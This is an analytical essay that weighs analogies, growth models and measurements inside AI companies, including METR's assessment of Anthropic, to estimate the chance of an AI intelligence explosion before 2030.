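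The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as a table with one column for each case. The rows show the similarities and differences between the cases, and the columns show how the features of each case depend on each other. For an analogy to support a prediction, Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the predicted one, and no known difference in anything essential to that link. Reid's argument fails this test because he gave no reason to think that moons and rotation produce life.

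Hesse's conditions are slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and correctly predicted that metal points would attract it, without knowing of any causal link. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore accepts any clear connection in the known case, including a statistical or mathematical one, provided that no known difference would break it in the new case. Bartha (2020) also agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal scheme, so each argument depends on the facts of its subject.

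Base rates and analogies require different knowledge. An insurer with records of a million smokers can estimate how many will die next year without knowing what will kill any of them. A chemist can learn a compound's melting point from one pure sample, but only because chemists know that samples of the same compound behave alike. Nobody knows whether processes that improve themselves behave alike.

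### From ape to human

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only humans have landed on the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution to argue that intelligence doesn't become drastically harder to improve as it approaches our level. If it did, each step should have taken evolution far longer than the one before. But *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*.

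Brain size is another clue. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, mutations that made the brain more efficient would have led to smaller brains that did the same work. Brains grew instead, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

Natural selection applied a roughly steady pressure from outside. An AI system that did AI research would itself supply the pressure, and more of it as it improved. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system would either get stuck early or improve faster and faster. Humans never improved themselves in this way because they couldn't use their discoveries to redesign their own brains.

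Other versions of the comparison support different conclusions. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes one in which humans control the future of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so smarter AI could control ours. This version is about how much power AI could have, not how fast it would improve. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes observes that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with one brain design. He infers that a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning algorithm could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 30 person-years of research or less. Such a leap wouldn't need AI to improve AI, so this version is weak evidence for that feedback loop.

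Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, replies that modern humans owe their power to culture as well as better brains. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn physics as we do, but nobody could teach it to them. Most of the growth in knowledge and technology came later, as people used language to accumulate discoveries. The step from no language to language, or from no lasting technology to some, can happen only once. AI can add to what we know, but Vinding expects the additions to matter less than that original step.

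Yudkowsky anticipated much of this reply. If language explains more of the Moon landing, individual intelligence explains less of it. But humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People take years to pass on a skill and often fail, while AI systems could transfer skills perfectly, and an AI as capable as Einstein could be copied thousands of times. Still, beginning to accumulate knowledge might matter more than later getting much better at it. The printing press is some evidence against that, since it came long after speech and writing and seems to have brought even larger gains.

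By Bartha's test, Vinding's objection seriously weakens the analogy. If better brains gave humans power by making culture possible, AI would need a new way of accumulating knowledge to repeat that step. Perfect copying might be one, but it hasn't been proven to have a comparable effect. The human case also doesn't support a change within months, because growth in Hanson's hunting era was extremely slow.

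Vinding's reply doesn't refute the argument about difficulty, but the argument has two other weaknesses, both of which Yudkowsky lists. Engineers may struggle with problems that evolution solved easily. There is also a selection effect, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to study how it happened. Even if the odds against it were a trillion to one, the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that intelligence had evolved there.

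Hanson's doubts about abstractions such as "intelligence" go back to a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. New abstractions are easy to invent, so Hanson wanted people to test them on familiar, well-documented cases before applying them to a distant one. Economists had tested their concepts of growth on many firms and countries, but nobody had done the same for Yudkowsky's idea of a mind's power to optimise. Yudkowsky points out that everyone in the economic record had essentially the same kind of brain, so the record can't show what happens when researchers themselves improve. This is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of ordinary growth, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's own concepts, so Hanson's objection to them stands.

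### The nuclear chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If a pile of uranium starts with $N_0$ neutrons, the number in generation $n$ is

$$N_n=N_0k^n$$

Below 1, the reaction dies out unless neutrons keep arriving from elsewhere. Above 1, it grows exponentially.

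On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. As Yudkowsky recounts, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Fermi could predict this because he understood the atoms and had calculated when the pile would reach the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction. Extrapolating from the earlier readings would have led him to expect another plateau.

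In AI research, the counterpart of $k$ would be the further increase in research speed that each increase causes. If $k$ is 0.5, the gains keep halving and research speed levels off, as in the earlier example of Good's machines, but it keeps rising if $k$ stays above 1. Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself corresponds to a $k$ of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At those values, feedback would make any speed-up from another source only 11 to 25% larger. The nearest thing to $k$ that researchers have tried to measure is the returns to research effort, which also has a threshold at 1.

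A table in Hesse's style shows where the comparison holds and where it doesn't.

| Fermi's pile | AI research |
|---|---|
| Neutrons produce more neutrons | Faster research produces AI that speeds up research |
| Every neutron is alike | Improvements differ, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first |
| Fermi could calculate $k$ in advance | Nobody has a comparable calculation |
| A generation lasts about a tenth of a second on average | A large training run can take three months or more |
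| Uranium can't push the control rod out | A capable AI might find ways around a bottleneck |

If the effect of each AI improvement on the next varies too much for a single number to describe, then nothing in AI research behaves like $k$, and the analogy loses the sharp threshold that was the reason to expect a sudden change. There would still be positive feedback, but that is common and usually undramatic. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam's example of Intel, which uses computers to design the chips for faster computers. But Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger, and so did Google's. Vinding adds that a million times as many software engineers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

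Crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee rapid growth either. Fermi's pile reached a $k$ of 1.0006, at which doubling takes about 1,156 generations. That took the pile two minutes, but at three months per generation it would take almost 290 years. With a $k$ of 2, it would take three months. An argument for a rapid explosion therefore needs a $k$ well above 1, short generations, or both.

Yudkowsky explicitly declines to argue by analogy from the nuclear pile and uses it only as a simple process to start from. It can't support much more than that, though it does show that a steady record doesn't rule out a sharp change, and it gives researchers a quantity to look for. Byrnes lists chain reactions, qualified by "arguably", among a few sudden breakthroughs that also include wheels on suitcases, but he concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential.

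### AI in mathematics

Mathematics is a closer comparison, because it involves the same companies and the same kind of AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

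According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, the search behind that result used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Patel estimates that one person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to do as much.

Patel offers the kind of causal link that Hesse asked for. Patel argues that AI advanced quickly in mathematics because the field rewards persistence and connecting ideas from different areas, and because people can verify the results. On this view, AI research has the same features. Companies want whatever makes training more efficient or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

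However, Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of mathematics. There are more possible one-line statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would get nowhere by working through them all. Mathematicians have to find the few questions worth asking, and Ord thinks their greatest achievements have been new fields, such as probability theory, that made new questions possible. In August 2026, Ord saw very little evidence that AI could find such questions or create such fields, partly because nobody has good benchmarks or training data for these skills.

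Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, without those abilities. And while mathematicians value many conjectures mainly for the theories they might lead to, a trick that makes AI training 5% cheaper is worth having even if nobody understands it. This is a good answer for small, cumulative gains. It is less convincing if progress depends on occasional new approaches, since people had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem precisely.

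Someone also has to decide what counts as better AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a critic named Cindy Wu argues that most of the work lies in turning fuzzy goals into measures that AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel replies that researchers already have such measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that succeed on one measure often help elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

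But Patel also says that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't edit Patel's videos. So success on checkable problems has not brought equal success elsewhere, and AI researchers who optimise checkable measures could face the same limit. Patel expects broad gains anyway, because GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything despite its gaps.

The difference most likely to weaken the analogy is that testing an idea in AI research may mean training a model, which takes much more computing power than checking a formal proof. Patel helped run a study of whether better data or better model designs explained more of the recent progress in the first stage of training, and spent up to about $100,000 on computing power. The study found that data explained more. If 10,000 agents each ran one experiment at that price, the total cost would be a billion dollars. The agents could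 think in parallel, as they did for Navier–Stokes, but many would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

The advance in mathematics also did not come from a feedback loop in which each proof made AI better at finding the next one. The advance is evidence that AI may soon take over most AI research, but it hardly bears on whether progress would then keep accelerating.

### From an analogy to a credence

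Some analogies only suggest a mechanism to investigate. Franklin ended his comparison of electricity with lightning by calling for an experiment. Darwin thought the analogy with selective breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", and went on to ask whether natural selection explained a large number of facts. The chain reaction analogy is useful in the same way, because it gives us a reason to investigate how strong the feedback is, though we can't learn its strength from the analogy.

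You can also treat an analogy as evidence and update on it with a likelihood ratio. The premise that AI will take over most research in time for an explosion before 2030 has a middle value of 50% in the earlier table. Suppose you think the probability that AI would have mastered checkable mathematics by now is 80% if the premise is true and 40% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability of the premise from 50% to 67%. With the other premises at their middle values, the credence in an explosion rises from 5.6% to 7.5%.

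Anyone who already had the mathematical results in mind when choosing the 50% should not adjust it for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty for Bayesians, because analogies usually draw on facts that people already know. People can use an analogy to set their prior or treat it as evidence, but they shouldn't do both. The likelihood ratio should also stay modest when someone searched many processes for one that took off, since such a search would probably succeed whether or not an explosion is coming.

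Textbooks advise that several analogies for the same conclusion strengthen it, but this is true only if the analogies can fail separately. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the premise that feedback outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas. They then consider three analogies: the step from ape to human, the chain reaction, and the printing press, after which the number of books written in Europe rose sharply. They judge that each would look convincing 60% of the time if the premise is true and 30% if it is false. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios of 2 gives 8, which moves the odds from 1:4 to 8:4 and the credence from 20% to 67%.

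But all three comparisons assume that each gain makes the next one at least as easy. Suppose people who find this assumption plausible are convinced by all three, and everyone else by none. The chance of finding all three convincing is then the same as for one, 60% if the premise is true and 30% if it is false. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 2, so the credence should rise only to 33%. If the second and third comparisons each add a little independent evidence, with a ratio of 1.2, the credence rises to 42%.

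| How the three analogies count | Combined ratio | Credence in the feedback premise | Credence in an explosion before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 20% | 2.8% |
| As one piece of evidence | 2 | 33% | 4.7% |
| As one, plus two small additions | 2.9 | 42% | 5.9% |
| As three independent pieces | 8 | 67% | 9.3% |

The last column again uses the middle values for the other premises. Double counting raises the credence from 4.7% to 9.3%, although the person has learned nothing more.

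One way to find this kind of overlap is to look for a single discovery that would undermine several analogies at once. Good evidence that the difficulty of finding new ideas in AI grows faster than the automated workforce would undermine all three of these. Sceptics can make the same mistake by counting Intel, Google and Moore's law as separate evidence, since people remained essential to the research in all three cases. An analogy can also overlap with a base rate. Hanson's growth modes include the shift from animal brains to hunting, so anyone who used that shift to set their prior has already counted the step from ape to human.

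## What growth models and measurements inside AI companies add

We can use analogies to argue that AI research may speed up further AI research, but not to estimate how strong that feedback is. Economists use an equation to describe how research turns into progress. Applying it to AI replaces the intuition that progress will be explosive with two parameters that people can try to measure. AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does, and in November 2026 an outside evaluator reported that progress at one of them was about twice as fast as before.

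### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write $A$ for the quality of AI software and $E$ for the research labour, human or automated, that goes into improving it. Leaving aside computing power and data, they model progress as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ describes crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double it. The parameter $\beta$ describes rising difficulty, and is larger the faster new ideas become hard to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

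$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Each time software quality doubles, rising difficulty divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. While people do the research, a company can offset this only by adding researchers. After full automation, if AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. $E$ then doubles whenever $A$ does, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. Overall, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if $\lambda$ is smaller.

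The letter $r$ means different things in different papers. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which they call the returns to research effort. Ord uses it for $1+\lambda-\beta$, the power to which $A$ is raised once $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. Both quantities cross 1 where $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, but elsewhere they usually differ.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Ratio $\lambda/\beta$ | Ord's exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
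|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 141% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 81% |

The last two rows have the same ratio, but the doublings shorten much faster in the bottom one. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between the parameters determines how quickly.

The equation fits some kinds of progress better than others. If $A$ measures how efficiently AI systems run, doubling it clearly yields twice as many automated researchers. If it measures how efficiently companies can train a system of a given ability, doubling it yields more capable researchers instead, and Chan and colleagues question the assumption that this doubles the labour. Ord says that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He treats the model as a rough lower bound, because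 automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimates the ratio from the history of three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% credible intervals are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

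Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, to calculate how fast an explosion would be. Each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

On these figures, the last 12 of the 17 months would bring almost three years' worth of software progress. An explosion before 2030 would require full automation by around the summer of 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, which would leave almost no time to spare. The calculation overstates the time needed in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers begin work. But it also requires software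 to improve about 360-fold before limits on further improvement push the ratio below 1.

The average $\lambda$ of 1.40 is oddly high. Ord caps this parameter at 1 because crowding should prevent twice as many researchers from producing more than twice as much. If we set $\lambda$ to 1 and keep the ratio the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. A value above 1 may mean that some of the gains attributed to researchers came from something else.

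Computing power is the obvious candidate, because it grew rapidly throughout the period in the data. Some software advances, such as the transformer, bring large gains when companies train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the historical ratio too high as a guide to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

Other errors could make the ratio too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a single brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, and the equations may not hold at the far higher rates of an intelligence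 explosion.

These estimates support the premise that feedback will outrun rising difficulty, which has a middle value of 40% in the earlier table of premises. They are better evidence than the analogy with evolution because they come from AI research itself. But they are too imprecise to justify near-certainty, and they don't bear on the premise about bottlenecks.

### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

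The growth equation above leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds it. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, scarce computing power caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

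When $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires a negative $\beta$, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

They estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, so labour and computing power are good substitutes.

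But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, which grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, hiring more researchers adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

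The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that automated researchers might get better at it.

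A ceiling on research effort needn't be low. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and computing power starts with a weight of one-third in the formula for research effort, unlimited labour can at most triple that effort. That rules out runaway growth, but it might be just enough to briefly fit three years of progress into one.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before an improvement can speed up research. The equations so far leave out this delay. Ord calls it the generation time, and shows that it can matter more than the size of each improvement.

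Under the equation $dA/dt=A^2$, starting from $A=1$, continuous improvement takes $A$ to infinity after one unit of time. If the improvements instead arrive once per unit of time, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is very fast, but $A$ is finite at every step, so reaching infinity in a finite time would require cycles that shrink quickly towards zero.

Ord doubts that cycles can shrink that far. Some, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, take decades. Better methods for a model's initial training take months to produce results, while an AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so they probably stop producing gains unless the slower ones continue too.

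If cycles can't get shorter than some minimum and each one improves AI by a fixed proportion, growth settles at a faster exponential rate. Suppose a cycle improves AI by 50% and automation cuts its length from six months to one. Progress becomes six times as fast and stays at that pace, so three years' worth takes six months, even though growth never heads towards infinity. So for the statement about 2030, how far companies can shorten the cycle matters more than whether the equation has an infinite solution.

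The same analysis limits what the estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ can prove. Researchers might measure an exponent of 1.2 while software improves tenfold, but growth never becomes explosive if the exponent later drops to 0.8 and stays there. A process that starts at 0.8 could also explode later if its exponent rises. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% wouldn't prove that growth is explosive either, since growth can accelerate like this forever without reaching infinity. Ord therefore recommends also tracking how the exponent changes and how far the generation time can fall.

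### What the companies report

No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can observe the complete feedback loop, but companies can measure how much of the work AI does now. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives March 2028 as the target for a more independent automated researcher. In a second report with the same main title, published in November, the company estimated that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

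The average covers tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% isn't the share of all research that AI can do.

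Measures of output are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

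People's own impressions of how much AI helps them work vary too much to establish the size of the effect. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the median estimate of how much the tools increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the question. The median estimate of the gain in speed was threefold. Value can rise less than speed if, for instance, people use the time saved on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

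All of these figures measure inputs to research, so they could rise a lot while the pace of progress changes little. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its own measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

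METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

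METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change.

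Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader should therefore treat the 80% as an informed judgement whose reasoning outsiders can't repeat. It still deserves weight because METR saw the data and had the right to say what was missing.

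Anthropic's own estimates were similar, although it had described them more cautiously. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

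The statement about 2030 requires three years of progress in twelve months, with AI doing most of the research. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has just made two years of progress in twelve months, though the two figures use different baselines. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

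### How solid is the factor of two?

The estimate depends on how one draws the trend line and which models one includes.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

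The low figure for all developers has at least two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

One model, Mythos Preview, accounts for part of the rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its scores, raises the possibility that Anthropic trained an unusually large model, in which case the pace would fall back once computing power returned to its trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could fit the public models, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as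 before also fit quite well. In that case, only the steeper trend would be a lasting change of pace.

A different objection concerns the cause. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

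$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{computing power for research})^{0.45}$$

If research labour and computing both double, progress doubles, but if labour alone doubles, progress rises by only 46%. On this account, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, not 80%. The difference matters because a software-driven explosion has to continue without additional chips. Published figures on Anthropic's research computing would do much to resolve the disagreement.

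The doubled pace also applies only to well-specified tasks, which people or programs can grade easily. Two weeks later, METR published an update on the abilities of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

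Choosing a research direction requires judgement of this kind, and it takes a long time to confirm that a choice was good. If AI keeps improving at coding and experiments but not at deciding what to try, people will still have to make those decisions, which will limit the speed of research. However, two test tasks are limited evidence for that conclusion, and most of the evidence on judgement comes from models that companies have already released.

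### From a doubled pace to a feedback loop

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of compounding growth. Cotra (2026) argues for compounding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

The first step is to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers for overall AI progress to double. A model's abilities depend on both software and the computing power used to train it. If computing power is growing no faster than before, software progress must be two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour has increased, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Faster progress also uses up the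 easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's guess to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

Suppose two years' worth of progress doubles the pace. At the present doubled pace, the next two years' worth takes twelve months. If the pace then doubles again, the next two years' worth takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The whole series adds up to two years. Cotra's own naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within one year.

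The weakest assumption is that each doubling leads to another. There has been only one doubling so far, and part of it may be due to Mythos or to extra chips. The tenfold figure isn't independent evidence, since Cotra derives it from the doubled pace by assuming that the acceleration came from labour. It also gives some reason to doubt an explosion, because if ten times the labour only doubles the pace, then on the same pattern tripling the pace takes nearly forty times the original labour.

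Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, checks each stage of the loop. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce more capable AI. METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a modest rise in benchmark scores seems to have brought much more labour. They also make the third stage look a bit stronger, because some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier.

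The second stage, where computing power could become the bottleneck, has hardly been tested. Progress did speed up without faster growth in training computing power, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps, but not against the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way".

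### Naam's objection

Naam published his case against an explosion in September 2026, before METR's assessment. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a $k$ of 0.1 to 0.2 in the chain-reaction comparison.

At the higher of those values, feedback would raise a 50% boost from new chips to at most 62.5%. Employees at such a company would notice real gains from AI every day, but the pace of progress would still settle at a new level. METR's headline figure doesn't rule this out, because it measures how fast Anthropic is moving, not how much additional speed that will generate. Cotra's arithmetic supports Naam on one point, since the help researchers get from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double its old level.

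Chan and colleagues partly agree. They wrote in the same month that the gains from automated research had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although they thought newer systems were probably approaching it.

The best answer to Naam is that $k$ can rise as AI automates more of the research. Better AI speeds up only the part that AI already does. If AI did half the work instantly, research could go at most twice as fast, but if it did nine-tenths instantly, the limit would be ten times as fast. Each improvement in AI therefore has more effect as automation spreads, and a $k$ measured before full automation will tend to be lower than the later one. By Anthropic's own measure, the automated share of its work rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

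This answer explains why the loop should get stronger, but doesn't show that it will become five to ten times as strong. If research requires large experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, $k$ could stay below 1 even with full automation. Naam's argument is strong against the claim that a self-sustaining explosion has already begun, but weaker as a forecast of what happens once AI does all the research, because we have no data on that yet.

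The statement about 2030 is also easier to satisfy than Naam's test, because progress can come from better and more plentiful chips as well as software. A loop that can't sustain itself could therefore still help fit three years of progress into one.

### The measurements still missing

The present speed-up at Anthropic has been measured, although with uncertainty. The claim that progress will keep accelerating after full automation is an inference from that measurement, historical estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and assumptions about experiments. The measurement and the claim belong to different premises in the earlier table, so each needs a separate update.

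Davidson says he updated strongly toward full automation coming soon and moderately toward an explosion following it. If those updates correspond to likelihood ratios of 4 and 1.5, the middle value for AI taking over most research in time rises from 50% to 80%, and the middle value for feedback outrunning rising difficulty rises from 40% to 50%. With the bottleneck premise still at 40% and a 70% chance of no deliberate halt, the credence in an explosion before 2030 doubles from 5.6% to 11.2%. Anyone who has already raised the first premise because of AI's success in mathematics should use a smaller ratio for it, since both kinds of evidence partly reflect the same improvement in models.

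Further data could narrow the remaining range considerably, and companies already hold much of it.

| Data | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending on human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers | How large are the returns to research effort, and how much of the speed-up is due to AI? |
| How often results from small experiments hold in the largest models | Can labour make up for scarce computing power? |
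| The time from one model's improvement to its successor's, for each stage of training | How far can the cycle shorten? |
| The share of research decisions, as well as code, that AI makes without help | How close is full automation? |
| The pace of progress over several more models, measured on tasks that require judgement | Did the pace step up once, or is it still rising? |

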